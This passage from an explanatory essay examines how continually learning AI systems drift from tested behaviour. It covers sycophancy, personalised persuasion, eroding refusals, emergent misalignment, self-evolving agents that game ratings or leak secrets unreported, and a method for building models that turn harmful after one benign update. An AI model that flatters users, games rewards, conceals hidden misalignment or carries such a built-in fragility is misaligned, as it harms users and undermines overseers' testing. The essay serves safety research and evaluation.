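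Releasing the change in a single update helped OpenAI to recover. The behaviour changed sharply over one weekend, so users could compare the new version with the one they remembered, and engineers had an older version to restore. Suppose that flattery had instead risen from 10 to 60 percent of answers through 100 updates, one every five hours. Each update would have added only half a percentage point, so none would have stood out during the three weeks of the rise.

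Even a slow cycle did not catch every problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. It had been in use for about a month without a comparable outcry. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how much harm can follow when a chatbot validates whatever a distressed person believes, but they can't show how many of the crises were due to training on feedback.

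Later in the year, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. That share is well below the 2 percent of users who were exploitable in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. They saw little sign of the targeting fading as the exploitable group shrank, but they did not report a result for a share as small as 0.15 percent.

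### The precedent of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and products that people see online, have learned from users' live behaviour for many years, usually from clicks, viewing time and return visits. If training on people's reactions changes what they want, it should already have happened with these systems.

A recommender can earn clicks by finding what a person already likes or by changing what the person likes. Suppose Tom clicks on 30 percent of cookery videos and 20 percent of angry political ones, but after ten angry videos he clicks on 50 percent of them. Over 100 videos, cookery earns 30 clicks and anger earns

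10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5 = 47

Training on the next click alone favours cookery, while training on total clicks favours anger, even though anger gets fewer clicks at first. Changing somebody's tastes loses clicks early and gains them later, so training favours it only if the reward includes clicks far enough into the future.

Developers do want recommenders to optimize for long-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one designed to bring users back. Return visits are rare, delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation, so the system uses earlier behaviour that predicts them. One of the better predictors was deep engagement with diverse content, which suggests that optimizing for the long term doesn't necessarily narrow people's tastes.

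The evidence that recommenders learn to change preferences comes largely from simulation. Williams and colleagues cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, in which systems trained on engagement did better by influencing their users. Both used simulated people whose tastes were designed to be changeable, so they show that the incentive exists and that systems can learn to act on it, but not how malleable real tastes are. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, report the view in a wider literature that personalised systems shape users' preferences as well as adapt to them, but describe the effect on "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers" as a claim.

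Large experiments on real platforms have found less. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably. The experiment could not rule out slower changes, or changes that years of ranked feeds had already caused and that three months would not undo.

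The precedent therefore gives more support to the worry that the system will take up Tom's evenings than to the worry that it will change his politics. Systems that learn from engagement do get more engagement, but after more than a decade of large-scale use, it is still unsettled whether they also change what people believe or value.

The effect could be stronger in chatbots than in feeds, because a recommender chooses among things that other people have made, while a chatbot can write whatever suits the person and adjust it after each reply. But training language models on distant rewards is difficult. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found the training too unstable to produce significantly more harm than their one-step and two-step versions.

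### How much tailoring adds

In the largest study, knowing about the individual added little to a model's influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personal information, such as the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, made the models more persuasive by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A conversation with a leading model moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points in all.

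Learning from reactions had a larger effect. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. They then had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly released models 2.32 points more persuasive, more than five times the effect of personal information. A model with 8 billion weights became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Leading models, which were already persuasive, gained only 0.63 points. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The immediate danger therefore seems to come more from what a system learns from everyone's reactions than from what it knows about any one person.

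Smaller studies of tailored persuasion have found mixed results. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an experiment in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans, and suggests that results vary with how researchers use the personal information. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so tailoring can make a system less persuasive if it guesses wrong about its user.

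To change someone's view on a subject, a chatbot also needs the subject to come up in conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, hidden instructions told it to argue against the person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The effect was small mainly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

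This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change a population's politics through everyday use. It is weaker evidence about Tom's case, because a system that gains from keeping him talking can try to do so in every conversation. Velez and colleagues also gave their chatbot fixed instructions, and it never learned which of its arguments had worked.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to Tom's situation. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot had either a memory of earlier conversations, a profile of the person drawn from a survey, or no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but neither kind of personalisation increased this or made them accept impossible suggestions more often in a test of over-reliance. Those whose chatbot had a memory did accept plausible suggestions slightly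 more often, though this was an exploratory result.

These studies count against the strongest claims about personal manipulation, but they didn't test continual learning. In most of them, a model received facts about a person and had to guess what would work. A system that learns from reactions doesn't need to guess, because it can keep whatever worked. The study by Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing individual learning, and it too found that using each person's data added little. But those data were ratings people had given two years earlier, in conversations that averaged fewer than four turns.

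None of these experiments let a system learn for months from one person's reactions while it was talking to them. Williams and colleagues considered repeated training on real users too expensive, and possibly unethical in the situations they studied. A company that retrains a companion chatbot on its users' behaviour would do much the same thing as part of its normal business. It would find out about the effects on people like Tom only if it measured something besides how long they stay.

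## Drift away from the tested behaviour

A system that learns from use can also change in ways unrelated to influencing people. Its behaviour can drift, which means it gradually moves away from what testers saw without anyone intending it.

This definition does not specify a cause. Catastrophic forgetting is one possible cause, since new training can overwrite CodeBot's refusals as easily as its Python skills. But a system can also drift by gaining an ability it lacked when it was tested. Deliberate poisoning is different because somebody wants the change, such as an attacker who feeds CodeBot bad examples. Drift also differs from manipulation, which depends on how a behaviour affects people rather than on whether it is new. A chatbot that manipulated users during its tests and still does so has not drifted. A chatbot can also drift without manipulating anyone, for example by gradually starting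 to answer everything in bullet points.

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez imagines two ways that CodeBot might drift within six months. Testers had found that it refused to write malware and could give only limited help with exploiting known security holes. In one scenario, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate work. CodeBot learns from these discussions and becomes much better at writing exploits, although nobody set out to teach it.

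In the other scenario, CodeBot refuses a request and the user objects that they are a security professional. Most users who say this are legitimate, so a system that learns from their satisfaction starts to refuse less. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object are honest and five are criminals. All 100 are pleased if CodeBot gives in and annoyed if it doesn't. The criminals' reactions look the same as everyone else's, so the feedback favours giving in every time.

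### Noise cancels and bias adds up

Suppose CodeBot refuses 95 percent of malware requests when it is released, and its developer then updates it every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. If each update moves the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points in a random direction, the rate will typically be about 0.4 points from where it started after a year, which hardly matters. If every update lowers the rate, it will fall by 17.5 points, to 77.5 percent.

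Real updates would contain both noise and bias. Suppose the random part of each shift is 0.1 of a point, ten times the size of the bias, so that an engineer who looked at any single update would see almost nothing but noise. After *n* updates, the bias has contributed 0.01*n* points and the noise typically 0.1√*n*. The two are equal after 100 updates, or about three weeks. By the end of the year, the bias has contributed 17.5 points and the noise about 4.

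Bias in the feedback therefore matters more than noise, and it is harder to remove. Collecting more reactions before each update, as Cursor does, reduces noise but not bias, because the proportion of criminals among the satisfied users stays the same.

The least realistic assumption in this example is that the bias stays constant. As CodeBot refuses less, fewer people have a refusal to object to, so the pressure may fade. Estimates of how fast systems drift are rough for similar reasons. Chu cites a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged after about 1,000 interactions, but such a figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude and depends on the simulation's assumptions.

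### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a stronger claim, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough changes. Selecting for alignment would not prevent this if developers kept using the same imperfect tests. The argument has four premises.

1. Only a small share of the possible settings of a system's weights and memory make it aligned.
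2. Changes made for other reasons therefore tend to move an aligned system away from alignment.
3. Developers can correct only the misalignment that their tests detect.
4. Repeated correction leaves behind the misalignment that the tests miss, and may also make the tests less reliable.

Clymer and colleagues compare this drift with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and the random motion of molecules spreads the heat out. A burner can keep the pot warm, but only until the gas runs out. Developers' tests play the role of the burner, and there is some reason to think that they also work only for a limited time. When researchers train a language model against a fixed reward model for too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family", so researchers limit the number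 of training steps.

Clymer and colleagues point out that the first two premises may also apply to hidden misalignment. A system that is misaligned and hides it from every test is also in an unusual state, so random changes should disrupt the hiding too. The hypothesis needs a reason why systems would move from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back again. One possible reason is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this.

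A reader raises a related objection in a comment on their essay. If changes damage what a model learned in fine-tuning, the model should go back to behaving like the pretrained model underneath. That might make it erratic but wouldn't give it a secret aim.

Selection may also work better than the third and fourth premises suggest. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of drifting and its own chance of being caught. Selection removed the agents that drifted quickly, so the survivors were increasingly slow to drift. The expected number of steps before an agent drifted grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, *t*. If it equals *ct* for some constant *c*, the chance of drifting at step *t* is about 1/(*ct*), and the losses add up to roughly

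(1/*c*) ln *t*

The population then loses about as much alignment between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. This result depends on starting with enough slow-drifting agents. In runs that started with fewer, misaligned agents had time to become undetectable before the drift slowed.

Their other simulation, which has only four parameters, shows how correcting a model could make a test less effective. Each time the detector reported misalignment, training pushed both the model towards alignment and the detector towards reporting less. They compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery floor, where every blow drives the nail in but also moves the box away. When they assumed that weakening the detector would also make the model less capable, the model stayed aligned.

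Developers can also replace their tests with better ones, and they may be able to make a model's character hard to change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic about character training, which teaches a model a consistent personality with good values. It suggests that a company could add a small amount of this training to every daily update.

Clymer and colleagues' own experiment was largely inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models and gave them dilemmas in which obeying the law conflicted with preserving themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning is mostly benign, even though nobody trained it to be harmless or honest. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or not a problem in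 practice. Other experiments support the second premise much more strongly than the idea that systems end up with hidden aims.

### Agents that improve themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, building up a memory, making tools or rearranging the steps of their work. They call it "misevolution" when this self-improvement causes unintended harm.

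In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly released model, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved the strategies that worked to its memory. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 percent with the saved strategies in its context window. It produced working harmful code for 20.6 percent of requests, up from 0.6 percent, so many of its attempts failed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

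Safety fell gradually in two small models that trained themselves on coding problems for 200 steps, with a safety test every ten steps. A simulated customer service agent with a memory instead behaved stably for more than 50 rounds, then suddenly got much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. That test used only ten questions at a time, so the exact course of the decline is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

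Rearranging an agent's work also changed its behaviour. Software spent 20 rounds searching for the best way to organise the agent's coding, and selected a method that writes three solutions and combines them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, even when the detail made it dangerous. The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents made or used tools unsafely in about two thirds of cases, but the experiments did not compare this with the same agents' behaviour before they began making tools.

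Experience of harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up notes from ordinary web and household tasks, without changing the models' weights. Every model then carried out harmful requests more often on all three safety tests. To check that the longer prompts were not responsible, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browser tasks that agents carried out.

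| Model | Before | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The notes had many examples of completing tasks and none of declining them, which made the agents more likely to act. Retrieving more notes at a time strengthened the effect. Most of the increase came early. The rate then stayed high, and in a run of more than 800 steps it rose slowly from about 52 to just over 55 percent. This looks more like a jump followed by a slow climb than the constant bias in the CodeBot example. Adding notes about refused requests reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

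It is hard to tell from experiments like these how often an ordinary user would run into trouble. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-improving personal assistant with an identical one that could not change itself. The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanged agents failed none, but the researchers had searched for tests with that outcome. Across all the tests they tried during that search, the self-improving agents failed 32 percent and the unchanged ones 24 percent. Both rates are probably too high for normal use, because these tests also came from a search for failures, but the eight-point gap is a fairer measure of what self-improvement added than the result on the 720 tests.

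The agents did improve, completing 47 percent of the selected tasks compared with 36 percent for the unchanged agents. One failure shows how a useful change can go wrong later. An agent revised a tool that had hidden private details by default so that it hid them only on request.

### Safety lost in harmless fine-tuning

Changes to the weights can erode safety in the same way. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems. Afterwards it complied with 66 percent of harmful requests. Compliance was 46.4 percent when they fine-tuned on programming tasks instead, and 6.2 percent with film reviews, so the loss of safety depends heavily on the task.

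Methods that researchers had developed against catastrophic forgetting prevented most of this. The best overall, called dark experience replay, keeps a small store of harmful requests, together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

*L*(θ) + λ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *L*(θ) is the error on the new task, *x* is a stored request, *z* is the safe model's scores for it and *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The model can learn mathematics freely, but it pays a penalty whenever its response to a harmful request moves away from the old one.

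With 250 stored examples, compliance after the mathematics training was 0.5 percent. When 30 percent of the customer's data was harmful, the method held compliance to 4.8 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. An older method, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for safety, left compliance at 44.8 percent after training on harmless mathematics.

Replay lowered accuracy on mathematics to 22 percent, from 24.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. In the tests where a tenth of the data was harmful, the mathematics model also refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent without replay. CodeBot's users would probably complain about these refusals, and a developer who responded to their complaints would be back in Barez's second scenario.

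A product that keeps learning would go through this many times, not once. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models on four tasks in succession, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. They used no stored safety examples. Instead, they measured how strongly each training example pulled on the weights, and trained only on the fifth of the examples closest to the median. Averaged over the four stages, harmful compliance was much lower than with ordinary fine-tuning:

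| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Selected examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 6.0% |

Training on a random fifth of the examples helped much less, so the benefit did not come simply from using less data. But the results varied widely between stages, and the selection did not fully stop the erosion, since Qwen2.5-7B still complied with more harmful requests than the roughly 2 percent it had complied with at the start. Selecting the examples also took 51 percent more computation.

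The examples with the strongest effect often required a very short answer where the model would normally have explained itself. Training on them moved the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its safety-trained one. Bach and colleagues connect this with an earlier theory that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used vastly more data than safety training. If they are right, fine-tuning would bias models towards that behaviour even if users' feedback were perfectly fair. Khattar and colleagues' finding that harmless instructions could make models more willing to follow harmful ones may be another instance of this bias.

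The reader of Clymer and colleagues' essay also predicted roughly this. The models lost their refusals, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they acquired aims. Losing refusals would still be a serious problem for a company selling CodeBot to the public.

Bach and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's safety can collapse abruptly once its weights have moved far enough in some direction. A long series of small updates might therefore leave the refusal rate almost unchanged for months, and then one more update of the same size could make it drop sharply. An engineer who extrapolated from past test results would not predict the drop.

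### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause harm well beyond lost refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues reserve the term for misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training, and that isn't just a sign of a model losing its abilities.

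The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. That suggests the model was learning something about the kind of assistant that would write such code for an unsuspecting user. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea by identifying a persona-like pattern in a model's internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. Other researchers put more weight on the intent the data implies or on the training process itself, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question open.

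CodeBot could receive this kind of training by accident. Insecure code often works, so programmers accept it, and feedback based on acceptance rewards it. But the effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly released models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

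This remedy suits a training run that has an end, but live reinforcement learning has no natural stopping point. A model can keep training on the same kind of code long after it has learned what it can from that code. However, these experiments used only insecure code, while CodeBot's users would also supply plenty of good code. Nobody has shown that an ordinary mixture of user feedback causes emergent misalignment.

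A harmless version of the same spread has occurred in a real product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to talk about goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

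The mentions of goblins increased because of a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some of the models' answers then went into the data for later fine-tuning, so each version learned from the previous version's answers about goblins.

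OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025 and withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after releasing GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and instructed its coding tool to avoid mentioning goblins.

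This happened on the old schedule, with months between versions and people reviewing each one. The habit was also unusually easy to spot, since anybody can search for the word "goblin". Searching for a word would not reveal that a model had become slightly more willing to accept a user's excuse.

### Agents that reorganise their values

In all these cases, the changes came from rewards, examples or notes. An agent might also change because it thinks about what it values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses this possibility as value systematisation, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Ngo's example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, who sees all those intuitions as following from the single aim of maximising welfare.

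Suppose CodeBot has learned to refuse requests for malware and to help people protect their systems. These rules conflict when a user asks for a working virus to test a defence. CodeBot reasons that both rules exist to reduce harm, decides that writing the virus would reduce harm on balance, and saves a note to do whatever reduces harm on balance. From then on, it estimates the likely harm of each malware request instead of refusing them all. The principle sounds reasonable, but CodeBot now behaves differently from the version that passed its tests, and it will be wrong whenever it misjudges the harm.

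Systematisation can also improve values. The essay mentions people who extended their moral concern to animals, but also the extreme view that killing everyone would be justified because it would end all suffering. Conflicts between values are one likely trigger for systematisation. Developers may also deliberately encourage reflection, as Anthropic does when it says it hopes Claude will examine and endorse its values. A change in beliefs could also trigger it. For example, an agent that cares about conscious beings might become convinced that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to decide what to care about instead.

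Researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen, and the essay notes that several reject its view. An agent needs to think about how to reach a goal, but it's less obvious why it would need to ask whether the goal is worth reaching. Developers might also build agents that don't question their instructions. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for competence would habitually question goals. It says this habit might not extend to the agent's most basic aims.

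The essay's case rests mostly on comparisons with human philosophers and describes no AI system that has reorganised its values in this way. Clymer and colleagues' impression of the evidence also counts against it, since most of the misalignment they had seen looked to them like a persona from the training data or a behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than a goal the model had arrived at by itself. But most of those models forgot their conclusions when the session ended. An agent that remembers has to reach such a conclusion only once, and copies that share its memory can adopt the conclusion without repeating the reasoning.

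Calculations of noise and bias would be little help in predicting this kind of change. CodeBot's refusal rate might stay the same through a thousand updates and then fall sharply because of a single persuasive argument.

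## Why a safety test expires, and how to test a system that keeps learning

Testing before release relies on a short inference:

1. The tested system behaved acceptably.
2. The released system is the same as the tested one.
3. Therefore the released system will behave acceptably.

The first premise was always uncertain, because testers can try only a tiny share of what users will ask. But the second premise holds for every user of a frozen CodeBot until the next version is released.

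If CodeBot learns only within a session, the second premise still holds at the start of each session. Testers can cover the rest of the session with long conversations, because every user begins from the same state. If CodeBot saves notes between sessions, the premise is false for the whole system but still true for the model inside it. By June, Ana's CodeBot uses notes that no tester has read. If the model's weights change with use, the premise is false for the model too. When all users share the new weights, testers have only one updated model to test, rather than one per user.

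In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez writes that a test of a learning system has a half-life. The test gradually loses value, but nobody yet knows how long a safety test lasts. A developer could test the system again after every change. It would take less work to find out once, before release, whether good behaviour will survive whatever the system learns, but ordinary tests cannot establish that.

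### What one harmless update can do

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves a limit on tests that examine only a model's answers. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Let *f*_θ be a model with weights θ, and let *O* be a set of forbidden pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is an answer that the model must not give to question *x*. The model is statically aligned if

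*f*_θ(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair in *O*

To define good behaviour that survives learning, Bakman and colleagues take some update data *V* and move the weights one step:

θ⁺ = θ − α∇*L*(θ; *V*)

Here *L* is the model's error on *V*, and α is the size of the step. The model is robust to *V* if the updated model still avoids every pair in *O*, whatever the value of α. This is a weak requirement because it covers only one step, and a product that learns for months will take many.

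The theorem holds for any forbidden pairs and any update data, under mild technical conditions. A statically aligned model may not be robust, and no test of its answers can prove that it is, even if testers can ask unlimited questions.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that *f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. In one copy both weights are 1. In the other, *w*₁ is 0.1 and *w*₂ is 10. Both copies return *x* for every *x*, so no question can tell them apart. Now train each copy once on an example where *x* is 1 and the correct answer is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the standard update adds to each weight a tenth of the other:

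First copy: (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 1.21

Second copy: (0.1 + 1) × (10 + 0.01) ≈ 11.01

The first copy moves a little way towards 2, and the second shoots far past it.

In a larger network, *w*₁ and *w*₂ become matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂. Replacing them with *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves every answer unchanged, because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one update on harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. The network must make some error on the update data, since otherwise the update changes nothing. The data must also overlap with the forbidden question in the network's internal representation. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide grows in proportion to its width.

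To see whether language models can behave this way, the researchers trained two small ones to minimise

*L*(θ; good answers) + *L*(θ − η∇*L*(θ; harmless data); bad answers)

The first term makes the model behave well now, and the second makes it behave badly after one update of size η on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that each model handled safely.

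| Data used for the single update | Original Llama 3B | Fragile Llama 3B | Fragile Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% | 23.2% |
| A different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 8.0% |
| School mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% | 85.3% |

In separate experiments, fragile versions of Llama began giving false answers to trivia questions or revealing facts about invented authors that they had previously withheld.

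Bakman and colleagues built these models on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces similar ones. The original Llama barely changed after the same updates. The result is therefore no reason to think that such updates would make most released models unsafe. It is more worrying for someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, because the supplier could have prepared it this way.

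The theorem also applies only to tests done before the update. A tester who updates a copy of the fragile Llama on everyday instructions and then asks the questions will find the fault, but one who updates it on school mathematics would probably pass the model. A trial update gives evidence about the kind of update tried, and a product in use will go through thousands of updates that nobody chose in advance.

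### Testing simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing a system's whole trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it gains experience. Before release, a tester would put copies of CodeBot through months of simulated work. Some copies would follow scripts, including ones written by attackers. Others would work with simulated users who respond to CodeBot's actions, or would choose their own next task. The tester would regularly pause learning, run the usual tests of skills and refusals, and then resume it.

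The results would show how many histories end badly, and under what conditions. They would also provide training data for a monitor, because each history contains many examples of a system's state at one moment, what happened to it next, and how it behaved afterwards. A monitor trained on these could use the state of Ana's CodeBot in March to estimate the chance that it will refuse too few malware requests by April. Pacchiardi and colleagues want such forecasts to include accurate margins of error, and a warning when a system is becoming harder to predict.

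Even a large set of histories can miss rare failures. If a tester runs 200 realistic histories and none ends badly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a product with a million users would fail 15,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 histories without a failure.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, built a test of this kind for office assistants with memory. They gave each assistant a long series of harmless tasks, such as handling messages for a medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they took a snapshot of its memory and asked the assistant the same 40 questions, without letting it save anything from them. They also put the questions to an otherwise identical assistant with no memory. They attributed a failure to memory only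 if the assistant without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

This comparison matters because simply counting failures over time can mislead. When the researchers ran an assistant on the emails of an employee at Enron, an American energy company heading for collapse, failures increased both with and without memory because the emails had become more sensitive.

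When the questions stayed the same, failures caused by memory usually rose as memory filled up. In the simulated workplaces, designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent, while a design that kept only recent material often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Typical failures included giving one patient's details to another and repeating an address that somebody had since corrected. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because the researchers chose questions that had made at least one design fail in a pilot. On randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but also rose.

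The same trend appeared in coding agents built on Claude and GPT-5.4. The researchers planted fake passwords in the agents' files and filled their memories with up to 20,000 tokens of routine work. Every combination of model and software they tested exposed the passwords more often as memory grew, and no agent ever reported a problem. There were only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's rates of 10 percent on one platform and 30 percent on another represent two and six tasks.

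Most existing tests of learning systems don't measure whether a system stays safe as it learns. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a sequence of related problems and rewards it for improving with experience, so a system could score well while its refusals eroded. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* observes that many tests supply a ready-made history, which shows whether a system can use that history but not what it would have learned from its own experience. Keeping a complete log doesn't solve the problem either, because the criterion for choosing updates may itself change, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns. If CodeBot gradually favors notes that save time, each saved note may look reasonable even as the collection becomes less cautious.

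### Small differences and separate end states

Simulated histories help with forecasting only if they resemble real histories closely enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two ways the resemblance could fail, both familiar from the study of physical systems that change over time.

In some systems, small differences grow quickly. Suppose two copies of CodeBot start one millionth apart, on a scale where 1 means completely different behaviour, and each update doubles the gap. After 20 updates the gap is about 1, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. At one update every five hours, this takes about four days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a forecast of CodeBot's behaviour by only ten updates, or about two days. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, although they understand the physics well.

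Nobody has shown that language models behave like this, but their history does affect their behavior. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The original model complied with 5.8 percent of harmful requests. After training, compliance ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending only on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last. A monitor could learn a regular pattern like that, so sensitivity to order does not by itself make forecasting hopeless. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that shuffling an assistant's past tasks usually left the upward trend in place, which suggests that for memory, what a system has stored matters more than when it stored it.

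The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns. Suppose CodeBot reads three of its notes at random before each task. Every note records whether it ran a security check that time. CodeBot does what most of the three notes say, then saves a note about what it did. If a share *p* of its notes record a check, it runs one with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

When *p* is 60 percent, this comes to 64.8 percent, so the share tends to rise until CodeBot nearly always checks. When *p* is 40 percent, it comes to 35.2 percent, and the checks tend to disappear. If a tester's simulated users all begin carefully, every copy could settle into good habits, and the tester would not learn that bad habits were possible.

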